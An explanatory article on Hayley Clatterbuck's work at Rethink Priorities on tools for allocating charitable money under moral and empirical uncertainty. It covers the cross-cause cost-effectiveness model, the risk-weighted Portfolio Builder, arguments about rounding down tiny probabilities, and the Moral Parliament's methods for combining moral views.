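# Hayley Clatterbuck and Rethink Priorities' tools for decisions under moral and empirical uncertainty

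## Hayley Clatterbuck, her team and the first model for comparing causes

Hayley Clatterbuck is a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how donors can do the most good with their money. She is on its Worldview Investigations Team, which examines how moral and empirical assumptions affect the choice between causes. Since 2023 the team has built interactive tools for people choosing between very different projects, such as malaria nets for children, better conditions for farmed hens, and research to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Users enter their moral views, factual estimates and attitude to risk, and the tools calculate which projects do best on those inputs or how to divide a budget between them.

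Clatterbuck's academic research is on animal minds, evolutionary biology and probability. At Rethink Priorities she also works on AI consciousness and on AI agents' attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities' staff page *Hayley Clatterbuck* lists her as an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, but that seems to be out of date. She writes on her own site that she resigned the post to be with family in Los Angeles and now teaches classes at UCLA alongside her research job.

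In August 2024 the team had five members: Clatterbuck, Bob Fischer, Arvo Muñoz Morán, David Moss and Derek Shiller. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues said they aimed to improve how resources are allocated inside and outside effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who look for the most effective ways to help others. Most of the team's work has several authors, so identifying her contributions takes some care.

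### The ideas behind the tools

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Laura Duffy, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, gives an example in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). One button has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so someone who maximises expected value presses the second button, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

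That puzzle gives the probabilities, but real donors have to supply their own as credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Duffy's average credence that hens are sentient (that their lives can go well or badly for them) is about 0.9, and for shrimp it is 0.4.

The team also expresses values in a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures health loss. A child's death 60 years early counts as 60 DALYs, and four years lived with a condition that health researchers weight at 0.25 count as one. The tools convert benefits to animals and to future people into human-equivalent DALYs averted.

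For animals, the conversion uses moral weight, which is how much a given harm or benefit to a member of one species counts relative to a human's. The team derives it mainly from an animal's "welfare range", the distance between its worst and best possible experiences, as a fraction of the human range. In the discussion under *What do RP's tools tell us about giving $100M* (2024), a team member illustrated this with headaches. If a chicken's range is half a human's, an hour-long headache for each of three chickens is as bad as one and a half such headaches for humans, so it would be less bad for one human to have the headache instead.

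The estimates come from the team's Moral Weight Project. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, its researchers reviewed 90 traits across 11 species and estimated about 33% for chickens. Duffy's report uses a mean of 0.29, conditional on hens being sentient, with a 90% interval from 0.02 to 1. She also considers a much lower range of 0.01 to 0.04. With the higher figures, campaigns to get hens out of cages avert more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. With the lower figures, the campaigns probably still avert more, but by less than a factor of ten.

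Many people would give a chicken a weight several orders of magnitude lower still, as a reader of the 2024 post objected. The team replied that it had not picked the numbers by intuition, and that people who dislike the implications should look for reasons to favour humans other than the reduction of suffering. That reply fairly describes what a welfare range measures, but it also means that a donor who has such reasons can't use the team's animal figures without adjusting them.

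Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Examples include an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that could last forever.

Decisions about where to give involve both empirical and moral uncertainty. A donor to a hen campaign may be unsure whether the companies will keep their promises, which is an empirical question, and how much a hen's pain should count compared with a child's illness, which is a moral one. Better evidence could settle the empirical question, but it is much less clear what would settle the moral one.

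### The 2023 series

The team's first tool came out of a series of reports called "Causes and uncertainty: Rethinking value in expectation". In the introduction, Fischer and Clatterbuck set out two common claims for examination: that donors should maximise expected value, and that doing so favours work on existential risk over everything else.

They worried about the first claim because a project's chance of success can approach zero without lowering its expected value, as long as the payoff grows to match. Insects and shrimp are so numerous that even a small credence in their sentience can rank helping them above helping people. The number of possible future people has the same effect on projects that might prevent extinction. On the second claim, they argued that reducing existential risk comes out best under some sets of assumptions but not others, and that a clear win usually depends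 on very unlikely outcomes of enormous value. The series did not defend any particular split of money between causes.

Clatterbuck wrote the report on animals of uncertain sentience, and she and Duffy devised a formula for donors who dislike actions that may achieve nothing. She had a smaller part in the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which Rethink Priorities released in November 2023. The credits list eight people as its designers and programmers: Bernardo Baron, Chase Carter, Agustín Covarrubias, Marcus Davis, Michael Dickens, Duffy, Shiller and Peter Wildeford. Shiller also wrote the overview. The credits list Clatterbuck as one of five people who gave "conceptual guidance".

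### How the model works

The model estimates how many human-equivalent DALYs a project averts per $1,000. Most of the inputs are unknown, so users enter a probability distribution (a range and a shape) for each one instead of a single figure. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each distribution, computes the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. This produces a spread of results, and their average serves as the expected value.

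The model treats chance events the same way. If a project has a 30% probability of failing, it fails outright in about 30% of the runs. Reducing every result by 30% would give the same average, but it wouldn't show a donor how likely the money is to be wasted.

What a user enters depends on the cause:

- For global health, only a range for the cost of averting one DALY. The defaults centre on outside estimates, such as those of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
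- For animal welfare, the size of the farmed population, the share of it that the project reaches, the improvement in each animal's life, how long the change lasts and what it costs. The probability of sentience and the welfare range then convert the result into human terms.
- For existential risk, the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, the size of the change in risk, and the yearly probability of extinction in successive eras. Users can also set how far ahead to count and how fast humanity might settle other star systems.

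By default, the count stops in the year 3023 and the population never outgrows the Earth. A separate module estimates the value of research that might shift money from a worse project to a better one.

In the default results from 2023 and 2024, which are now of historical interest, direct cash transfers averted 2 DALYs per $1,000, a project at GiveWell's funding threshold averted 21, and a cage-free campaign averted about 708. When a reader pointed out that GiveWell's figures implied 1.2 for cash transfers, the team replied that such values were accurate only to within roughly an order of magnitude.

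### What the team found

When users assume a long future, the value of existential-risk work depends far more on two deeply uncertain quantities, the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space, than on anything else. The team assumed that settlers would spread at a constant speed in every direction, so the inhabited region is a growing sphere. At speed v its volume after t years is proportional to v³t³, and adding up the population over a future of T years gives a total proportional to v³T⁴. Doubling the number of people around each star therefore doubles the total, while doubling the speed raises it eightfold and doubling the duration raises it sixteenfold. Clatterbuck (2024), in her talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, likewise named the persistence of a project's effects and the future path of growth as the strongest contributors to expected value across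 the series.

With parameters the team found plausible, existential-risk projects have the highest expected value in the long run, but 150,000 runs are far too few to show it. One reader suggested that this is because, if a project has something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, only one or two of those runs include any effect on extinction. In some of the runs that do, the project will cause extinction instead of averting it. Rethink Priorities reported that the average swung between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of runs. The ranking therefore depends more on scenarios that nobody can rule out than on anything known about the projects.

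One team member changed their mind after using the model. In the 2024 discussion with Clatterbuck and colleagues, this person said that the direction of the long-term future now seemed to matter more than whether there is one, and that AI policy work outside safety was probably better than work on preventing extinction. These views go beyond what the model calculates, because it assumes that future people will be as well off as people today and does not represent changes in the future's direction.

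The comparison between animal and global health projects is more stable. The best animal projects had a much higher expected value than the best global health projects, though they were somewhat more uncertain. The team first listed this result as surprising, but later agreed with a reader that the team's moral weights had made it predictable.

Outsiders have checked some of the arithmetic. In the comments on *What do RP's tools tell us about giving $100M*, a reader trying to reproduce the hen figures noticed that one input was labeled "per dollar" where the calculation used thousands of dollars. The team confirmed that only the label was wrong. The reader then reproduced Duffy's estimate at around 1,200 human-equivalent DALYs per $1,000, and got about 2,100 with a different assumption about how long hens lay eggs. Both figures are higher than the model's default, so the case for hens does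 not depend on an arithmetic error. It still depends on the welfare range, which the reader took from the team. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (2024) later provided a fuller replication.

The team was most surprised to find that, even for ordinary projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, including results too rare and too large to fit on the charts. For example, a model might multiply three independent quantities, each of which is usually 1 but has a 5% chance of being 10. Two or more of them are 10 in only 0.7% of runs, yet those runs supply more than a quarter of the average result. This is a problem for users because they have the least evidence about the extremes of a distribution.

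### Objections to the comparison

The most damaging criticism was that the estimates for different causes are not comparable. A reader of the launch post pointed out that the estimates for existential-risk projects include benefits over as much as 1,000 years, while the global health figures are stipulated. Cash transfers, for example, may add $2.50 to a local economy for every dollar given and could make that economy grow faster, but the figures include neither effect.

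Rethink Priorities replied that it had modelled the kind of value people traditionally ascribe to each cause. It said that including side effects would add a lot of noise, and that the choice of which ones to include could determine the result. It called the model a starting point for thought. This explains the asymmetry, but a donor who cares about the long term still gets a long-term estimate for one cause and a short-term estimate for the others.

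Another reader thought the model was far too pessimistic about the future. This reader feared that it undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because it left out digital minds and other advanced technology. The team accepted that the model underestimated the far future, but noted that users could enter near-lightspeed expansion or a quintillion minds per star. Doing so would widen the mismatch, since only the existential-risk figures would grow.

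Readers also doubted the default settings, such as a project on AI misalignment that spends over $8 billion for a 3% chance of success. The team defended that figure, arguing that money alone may not solve the technical or political problems, but it told people to put very little trust in the defaults generally. It had planned to offer fairly authoritative numbers, but its members could not agree on them. One critic replied that most users would keep the defaults anyway, and the team called this a fair criticism.

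The software also draws each input independently of the others, a problem that no choice of defaults can fix. If projects are more likely to backfire in the same worlds where humanity expands quickly, the expected value of existential-risk work could be massively negative. The team raised this possibility itself but had no estimate of the correlation.

### Why build general tools at all

In Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* (2024), Clatterbuck, Fischer and Muñoz Morán argue that so much guesswork is a reason to use tools rather than make a quick calculation for each decision as it comes up. They start by pointing out that few claims deserve full confidence. Even the claim that saving children's lives is good is open to some doubt, because the survivors may go on to eat animals that lived miserable lives. If that claim merits a credence below 1, a claim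 about the success rate of a particular AI policy project merits a much lower one, and the case for any one cause depends on many such claims.

A general tool helps, they say, because its builders have to state how the quantities relate before they know which project will benefit. Without one, it is easier to make ad hoc assumptions, such as discounting for failure in one estimate and forgetting to in the next. Users can also change one input at a time and see how the answer changes. The 2023 model was only partly general by this standard, since it derived the value of two causes from their components and took the value of the third as given.

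Some critics think the uncertainty is too deep for this kind of modeling. One reader cited the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who argues that no compelling decision theory both accounts for how little we know about the long term and supports effective altruism's usual priorities. Clatterbuck and colleagues admitted that they could not convincingly explain where Mogensen goes wrong. They defended using precise probabilities as reasonable for practical purposes, because the alternative might be not to compare expected values at all.

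The model also didn't give donors enough information to divide a large budget. It estimates the good done by the next $1,000 given to each project, so a user can rank the projects. But a donor with $100 million cannot just give it all to the top project, because each extra dollar does less good as a project receives more money. Dividing the budget requires an estimate of how quickly that happens. The team included one in its Portfolio Builder in 2024 and in the model behind the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026.

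## Attitudes to risk and the Portfolio Builder

The Portfolio Builder splits a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users describe each cause and choose an attitude to risk, and the tool finds the split that scores best. Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller built the tool, which Rethink Priorities presented as a beta version. Clatterbuck co-wrote the introduction and was the sole author of a companion post that works through key cases. She also wrote essays on whether a reasonable donor could hold two of the attitudes to risk the tool offers.

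### What users enter

Users can answer four opening questions or set the parameters themselves. For each cause, they choose how much good a success would do, how quickly returns diminish, and how likely spending is to succeed, achieve nothing or backfire.

The tool turns these answers into a distribution of outcomes with three peaks: positive for success, around zero for futility and negative for backfire. For example, money for animals may achieve nothing if the animals turn out not to be sentient, and a new AI research institute could do harm by drawing attention to dangerous capabilities.

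Diminishing returns follow an isoelastic curve, on which the value of the next dollar falls as a power of the amount already spent. If the power is 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the good done. A donor who maximises expected value should divide money between causes so that the last dollar does as much good in each. Suppose that, at any given level of spending, the next dollar does twice as much good in one cause as in another. The better cause then gets four times as much money as the other if the power is 0.5 for both, and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1.

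The tool assumes that results in different causes are independent and that no other donors exist. Since other donors do exist, Rethink Priorities suggests that donors use the tool to find the best split of a whole community's giving, compare it with what the community gives now, and give their own money to the causes that are underfunded by comparison.

### Giving more weight to bad results

The simplest attitude to risk on offer is to maximise expected value. The main alternative is difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU), a formula that Clatterbuck and Duffy devised for the 2023 series and that Duffy applied to seven projects in a report on risk for Rethink Priorities. They adapted it from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who discusses giving in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*. While Buchak's theory can give extra weight to the worst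 states of the world, DMREU gives it to the worst effects of the donor's own action, so a gift that achieves nothing counts as a poor result however well the world is doing.

To calculate it, list the possible effects from worst to best: x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Start with the worst, then add each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

DMREU = x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

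Here p₂ is the probability of an effect at least as good as x₂, and r(p) = pᵏ. When k is 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. When k is above 1, r(p) is smaller than p, so the better effects get less weight than they do in the ordinary expected value.

Few donors know their own k, so Duffy's report uses a test question: if you could either save 10 people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000, what chance of success would you need to take the gamble? Someone who maximises expected value needs a 1% chance. Someone who needs 5% has a k of about 1.54, because 0.05 to the power of 1.54 is about 0.01, and 1,000 times that is 10.

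The introduction to the Portfolio Builder uses 1.54 as its example of "a bit of risk aversion", but Duffy had called the same level moderate. She based it on her own intuitions and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a better than 5% chance. This is thin support for a number that can redirect a whole budget, though the poll suggests that the attitude is fairly common.

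DMREU also gives donors a reason to diversify even when returns don't diminish. If each of two charities has an independent 50% chance of turning the whole budget into 100 units of good, splitting the money raises the chance of doing some good from 50% to 75%. The expected value is 50 either way, but at k = 1.54 the score rises from about 34 to about 38.

The tool has two other risk-averse options. Weighted-linear utility, which also appears in the 2026 model's risk profiles, gives bad effects extra weight based on their size, whereas DMREU bases the weight only on their rank. Tail exclusion drops the most extreme outcomes at both ends, up to a threshold such as 0.5% probability, and takes the expected value of the rest.

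### A worked example

In one of Clatterbuck's key cases, a donor cares about existential risk only for its effects over the next 120 years. If the world's population and quality of life stay about the same, roughly 1 trillion DALYs are at stake. If a successful project cuts the risk by 3 basis points (0.03 percentage points) for every billion dollars, each billion is worth 300 million DALYs, or 300 per $1,000.

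If the donor treats 300 as the project's overall expected value, the tool tends to allocate the entire budget to existential risk. Clatterbuck thinks this estimate is too generous because 300 is the project's value if it works. She suggests trying a 10% chance of success, a 1% chance of backfire and an 89% chance of no effect. If a backfire does as much harm as a success does good, the expected value falls to 27, close to the 25 she takes from Duffy's most plausible scenarios.

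For comparison, she describes a global health project with a 70% chance of success and an expected value of 22. If it otherwise achieves nothing, a success must be worth about 31. The two projects then score as follows, in DALYs per $1,000:

| Project | Expected value | DMREU at k = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 27 | about 4 |
| Global health | 22 | about 18 |

For existential risk, the DMREU calculation starts at −300, adds 98.5% of 300 for avoiding a backfire, and adds 2.9% of 300 for success. It therefore treats the 10% chance of success as 2.9% and the 1% chance of harm as 1.5%. This simplifies the tool's own calculation, which also includes the spread around each peak, diminishing returns and the combined results of the whole portfolio.

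The example also depends on what counts as making a difference. It counts the project as a success if the project lowers the risk, even though the catastrophe might never have happened anyway. In Duffy's report, DMREU counts an existential-risk project as a success only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. By that standard, spending a billion dollars has a 3 in 100,000 chance of success and a 3 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected value is still 27, but the DMREU score drops from about 4 to about −4.5, so the donor would do better to keep the money. Clatterbuck lists the choice between these standards as an open question.

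### What the tool recommends

Under expected value, the tool usually gives most of the budget to existential risk, and often all of it. In one Rethink Priorities example, a user is optimistic about global health and animal welfare and pessimistic about the chances of existential-risk projects, but thinks their successes would be enormously valuable. Expected value gives this user's whole budget to existential risk, while DMREU at k = 1.54 divides it between the other two causes. If the payoff from existential-risk work is 10 or 100 times larger, some of the risk-averse options, including tail exclusion with a 0.2% threshold, also give existential risk everything.

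Under expected value, existential risk receives less money when the donor looks only 120 years ahead. With the probabilities in the worked example, the tool gives some of the budget to global health and animals. If global health is almost certain to succeed, it gets most of the money. If the first $1,000 spent on animals averts 1,000 DALYs, animals get the whole budget.

Duffy's 2023 results support the same conclusion. The riskiest long-term project she considered averted over 100,000 DALYs per $1,000 in expectation, but at k = 1.54 its score was below −100,000. Donors who would take the 1,000-person gamble only at 3% or better, which implies a k of about 1.3, would reject all of the existential-risk projects she considered. So the result holds at milder risk aversion than in the tool's example, at least on Duffy's strict standard for making a difference.

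Animal projects vary more. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* compared hypothetical projects for humans, chickens and shrimp. The shrimp project had a much higher expected value than the human one, but aversion to achieving nothing reversed that ranking. The chicken project beat both in each case, because chickens are numerous and likely to be sentient. In Duffy's report, cage-free campaigns for hens scored well under nearly every type and level of risk aversion. Rethink Priorities gives this as a reason to try several decision theories, since donors don't have to settle which one is right if a project does well under most of them.

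Diminishing returns can reverse any of these results. In another key case, Clatterbuck assumes that animal projects have been extremely cost-effective but that the best opportunities are gone, so returns fall quickly. Even with optimistic figures for animal projects and pessimistic ones for the other causes, the tool gives animal projects almost nothing when it maximizes expected value. If returns fall slowly instead, animal projects get the whole budget. She calls the importance of this input "both obvious and under-appreciated" and concludes that research on how to increase a cause's capacity to use money could be very valuable. She chose her settings to illustrate the tool, so the cases show which inputs matter but not where real money should go.

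### Is it benevolent to want to make a difference?

Donors who choose DMREU may think that they are just being careful about doing good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this kind of caution can conflict with wanting the world to go well. Their main example is a coin toss that affects both how good the world is and how much an action achieves. With sample numbers filled in, the world's total value is:

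| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

Action A adds 10 however the coin lands. Action B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. At k = 1.54, A scores 10 and B about 7.6, so A is the better choice under DMREU.

But A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal probability, and B leaves it at 10 or 22. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels, so it stochastically dominates A. Someone who cares only about how good the world is has no reason to choose A.

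The problem can be worse when several donors think this way. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between saving two lives while causing some small harm, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that if both people take them, exactly one succeeds, saving four lives without the harm. But each person may choose the safe option to be sure of making a difference. At k = 1.54, each would accept a harm equivalent to about 0.6 of a life to avoid the gamble.

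Clatterbuck has two replies to the coin case. The first is that difference-making risk aversion could be a practical strategy for people who ultimately want the best world. A donor to a malaria charity can make an educated guess about how much good the gift will do, but has almost no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Paying attention to the good the gift will do, which the donor can estimate, might lead to better decisions.

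She has serious doubts about this reply. The strategy doesn't account for how good the rest of the world is, which matters a great deal to anyone averse to risk. A millionaire, for example, can be more relaxed about a $10 bet than someone with $100. She says the strategy is probably "not always, maybe not very often" an effective way to be benevolent.

The coin case requires an unusual coincidence, because B dominates A only if the world is between 10 and 12 units better on heads than on tails before anyone acts. Clatterbuck thinks that diversifying, or choosing malaria over existential risk, probably isn't dominated in this way. But she also discusses the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that if we are uncertain enough about the value of the rest of the world, the action with the higher expected value will almost always stochastically dominate the other, unless its chance of success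 is minuscule. In many of his cases, neither action dominates for any particular value of the rest of the world, and one dominates only once the uncertainty is included. Clatterbuck leaves open whether that discredits the donor's preferences or this way of treating the uncertainty.

Her second reply is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. Many people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than an equally reckless one who gets home safely, which suggests that they care about what people actually cause. Many also think a life that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad with the same total happiness, so perhaps improvement matters as well as the total. She also imagines a funder who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects with a 1% chance of being sentient. Onlookers might object that the money almost certainly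 does nothing, and their objection needn't come from worry about the meaning of their own lives, the motive Greaves and colleagues suspect.

A reader raised the case of someone who pushes a paramedic aside to save a life personally, but less competently. Clatterbuck agreed that this is a very difficult objection to the idea that being the cause of good is always valuable. She suggested instead that it is valuable for somebody to make a difference, no matter who. That version avoids the vanity, but it also gives a donor less reason to be cautious about any one gift, since a community that makes many risky gifts can expect some of them to succeed.

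The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on the strategy producing good worlds. On this view, however, choosing DMREU in the Portfolio Builder means acting on a moral belief that making a difference has value in itself, and a donor without that belief has much less reason to choose it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Tail exclusion addresses a different problem. Maximizing expected value can mean handing your wallet to a stranger who promises to return a billion times its contents tomorrow, if you think the chance they will keep the promise is greater than one in a billion. One way to avoid this is to round very low probabilities down to zero. In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Clatterbuck argues that this can be reasonable, but only for certain kinds of low probability.

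Clatterbuck distinguishes known chances from credences based on thin evidence. A fair roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, and a gambler can calculate the chance of a long run of 12s, however small. Nobody has a comparable model of how often strangers who make extravagant promises tell the truth. We may not be able to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1 in 900 million on such evidence, much as we can't distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm with a ruler marked only in centimetres. She argues that when the evidence is this coarse, we may treat the probability as zero in our decisions without believing that the outcome is impossible.

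The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a counterexample to any policy of rounding small probabilities down to zero. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice for an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If all of them act, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, but nobody will act if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million.

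As stated, the asteroid case involves known chances, so Clatterbuck's defence doesn't cover it. She therefore considers a harder version in which each person knows only that the chance of success lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. She admits that rounding down seems reckless here. She replies that when the evidence permits a range of credences, the consequences of a mistake can help decide which one to act on. Wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth, so people should act on a higher credence.

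Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is more acceptable when every option carries a tiny chance of disaster. For instance, terrorists might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards the Earth. The decision then depends on comparing several tiny probabilities that nobody knows much about. She warns donors against counting the small chance that a project prevents an AI catastrophe while ignoring the small chance that it causes one.

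In the comments, a reader argued that Clatterbuck had replaced an arbitrary probability threshold with an equally arbitrary judgment about how poor the evidence must be. The reader also said that choosing credences on ethical grounds sounded like motivated reasoning, and thought that considering the stakes belonged to decision theory. Clatterbuck replied that real people have to weigh many things when deciding whether to round down, and that she doubted any theory could state the rule clearly. She conceded that this was "probably not a very satisfying response". The reader then asked why a decision theory couldn't be just as vague and sensitive to context.

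The reader seems right about the threshold, since Clatterbuck gives no way of calculating it. But her distinction still explains why the stranger's promise and the original asteroid case deserve different treatment even though the probabilities are similar.

But the Portfolio Builder doesn't make that distinction. Its tail exclusion applies one threshold to all extreme outcomes, whether their probabilities come from good evidence or guesswork. The example thresholds of 0.2% and 0.5% are also hundreds of thousands of times higher than the 1 in 100 million in the asteroid case. So Clatterbuck's argument doesn't justify the setting as it stands. Donors who want to follow her advice would have to decide for themselves which of their low probabilities reflect ignorance.

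Users who can't choose between these attitudes to risk can assign a credence to each and select a method for combining the results. The team's other 2024 tool, the Moral Parliament, applies the same approach to disagreements about morality.

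## Combining moral views in the Moral Parliament

The Moral Parliament is a tool for donors who find several moral theories plausible, and for groups whose members disagree about morality. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and the parliament divides a budget. A donor who is equally confident in Kantianism and common-sense morality might give each ten delegates.

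The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the moral parliament in 2009 as a way of handling moral uncertainty. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the original proposal had delegates bargain and then vote, but left many details open. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord favoured a version with proportional chances voting, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Rethink Priorities' tool instead lets users choose among eight methods. Muñoz Morán and Shiller developed the tool in 2024, and Clatterbuck and Fischer wrote the post that introduced it.

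### From moral views to scores

In this tool a worldview is a set of weights, normally between 0 and 1, covering five things:

- Beneficiaries: how much humans, other mammals and birds, fish and invertebrates matter.
- Population: how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the far future.
- Type of effect: whether creating good things counts as much as preventing bad ones.
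- Type of value: how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity count.
- Risk: how far to avoid bad or unlikely outcomes.

The tool's Kantian gives humans full weight and other animals none. She cares about justice and equity but not about pleasure or pain, puts much more weight on averting harm than on doing good, and is highly risk-averse. The hedonist gives full weight to pleasure and pain and none to flourishing, and weights animals by their capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The default figures for animals come from the team's work on moral weights.

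The tool includes 19 hypothetical projects. Users can edit how each project's benefits divide among the categories, such as 90% to humans and 10% to mammals and birds. They can also edit the project's scale, which is how much good a success would do according to someone who fully valued all its effects, and its chances of achieving nothing, backfiring or doing much better than expected.

To calculate a score, the tool multiplies the share of benefits in each category by the worldview's weight for that category and adds up the results within each dimension. It then multiplies these totals together and by the scale. The tool treats risk differently because risk concerns the whole spread of outcomes. A risk-averse worldview gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

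The tool multiplies across dimensions, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. For the Kantian, a project that helps only shrimp scores zero however many shrimp it helps, and so does a project whose only benefit is relieving human pain.

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe a later version for health policy in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. For example, they give a libertarian worldview a weight of 1 on autonomy and 0.2 on general well-being. They assign mask mandates a −0.2 share of autonomy and a 1.2 share of well-being, so the weighted sum on that dimension is 0.04, compared with 0.36 for voluntary vaccine outreach. After multiplying by the other dimensions, outreach keeps about 21% of its scale and mask mandates about 1.6%.

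This example also shows why some moral views fit the tool badly. A libertarian may think it wrong to force people to wear masks whatever the benefits, but the tool gives the mandate only a low score. If the mandate's scale were 13 times larger, it would score higher than outreach. Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on violating rights, shouldn't be treated as simple subtractions from a project's value. They think the philosopher Seth Lazar's work on expressing such theories in terms of utility is promising, and that other kinds of dimension might help.

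It's not obvious how to add a ban. An infinitely negative score would rule out a project, but if the parliament then averaged scores across worldviews, even a 1% credence in the theory that bans the project would be enough to rule it out. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that deontologists, who judge acts by duties and prohibitions as well as results, may care more about which acts are permissible than about how to rank them. For now, the Kantian delegates only roughly represent Kantians.

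### Eight ways to reach a decision

Suppose a donor gives some credence to three worldviews, which score three projects as follows:

| Worldview | Credence | Malaria | Shrimp | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-focused | 0.40 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Human-focused | 0.35 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Animal-focused | 0.25 | 10 | 400 | 5 |

If returns don't diminish, the eight aggregation methods give these results:

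| Method | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the highest credence | All to AI safety |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Averages the scores, weighted by credence, and picks the highest | All to shrimp |
| Maximin | Makes the lowest score that any worldview gives the split as high as possible | 68.6% malaria, 24.5% AI safety, 6.9% shrimp |
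| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the project with the fewest votes and transfers them, until one has a majority | All to malaria |
| Borda voting | Awards points for each project's rank, weighted by credence | All to AI safety |
| Approval voting | Picks the split that the most delegates score above a threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Moral Marketplace | Gives each worldview a share of the budget equal to its credence | 40% AI safety, 35% malaria, 25% shrimp |
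| Nash bargaining | Starts from the marketplace split and looks for changes that suit every worldview | Same as the marketplace |

Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty the way expected value treats empirical uncertainty. Shrimp get 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 400 = 124, compared with 43 for AI safety and 24 for malaria. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend this method against My Favorite Theory where it can be applied. One attraction is that it counts the 60% of the donor's credence that lies outside the favourite theory.

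But the method needs scores that are comparable across worldviews. The moral theories don't provide a common unit, so the comparison relies on the tool's weights. Here, the animal-focused worldview's score of 400 accounts for most of the winning total. Rescaling the scores so that the top-scoring project under each worldview gets 100 narrows the lead to 49 against 44 for AI safety.

Voting on rankings avoids this problem by ignoring how strongly a worldview favours a project. In the ranked-choice vote, the shrimp project gets the fewest first-choice votes and drops out. The animal-focused delegates then switch to malaria, which they barely prefer to AI safety, and malaria wins with 60% of the vote.

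Under Borda voting, adding an option can also change the winner, even if no worldview changes how it ranks the original options. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, AI safety wins with 1.15, ahead of malaria with 0.95 and shrimp with 0.90. If a second malaria project is added and every worldview ranks it just below the first, the original malaria project wins with 1.95, while AI safety and shrimp get 1.55 each.

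Approval voting is sensitive to its threshold. If delegates approve of any split that scores at least 35, they can all approve of one that gives most of the money to malaria. If they require a score of 40, no split satisfies them all. The highest approval possible is then 65%, from the future-focused and animal-focused delegates, which can be reached by giving all the money to shrimp, for example.

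In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores an approach similar to the Moral Marketplace. Agents representing moral theories receive resources in proportion to the credence in each theory, then bargain over how to use them. Plant notes that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had given a technical account of this approach and tentatively judged it inferior to the leading alternative.

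Nash bargaining calculates how much each worldview gains over a default, which is what that worldview would get without an agreement, and picks the option with the highest product of these gains. In the example, any change from the marketplace split leaves at least one worldview worse off, so there is no bargain to make. A member of the team later said that the tool often found few bargains for this reason, and that results were very sensitive to the choice of default.

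The team member gave an example with two worldviews. Compared with the status quo, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them gains of 4 and 6, so B wins by 24 to 20 when the gains are multiplied. If the default is instead the worst possible world, and only the first worldview gives weight to the immense suffering far away in it, the gains become 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000, even though the options are the same.

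### Trying the tool on real disagreements

Rethink Priorities tested how much factual assumptions matter with the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of a shrimp project. Even so, most worldviews don't rank it especially high. In a parliament where every worldview had the same number of delegates, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

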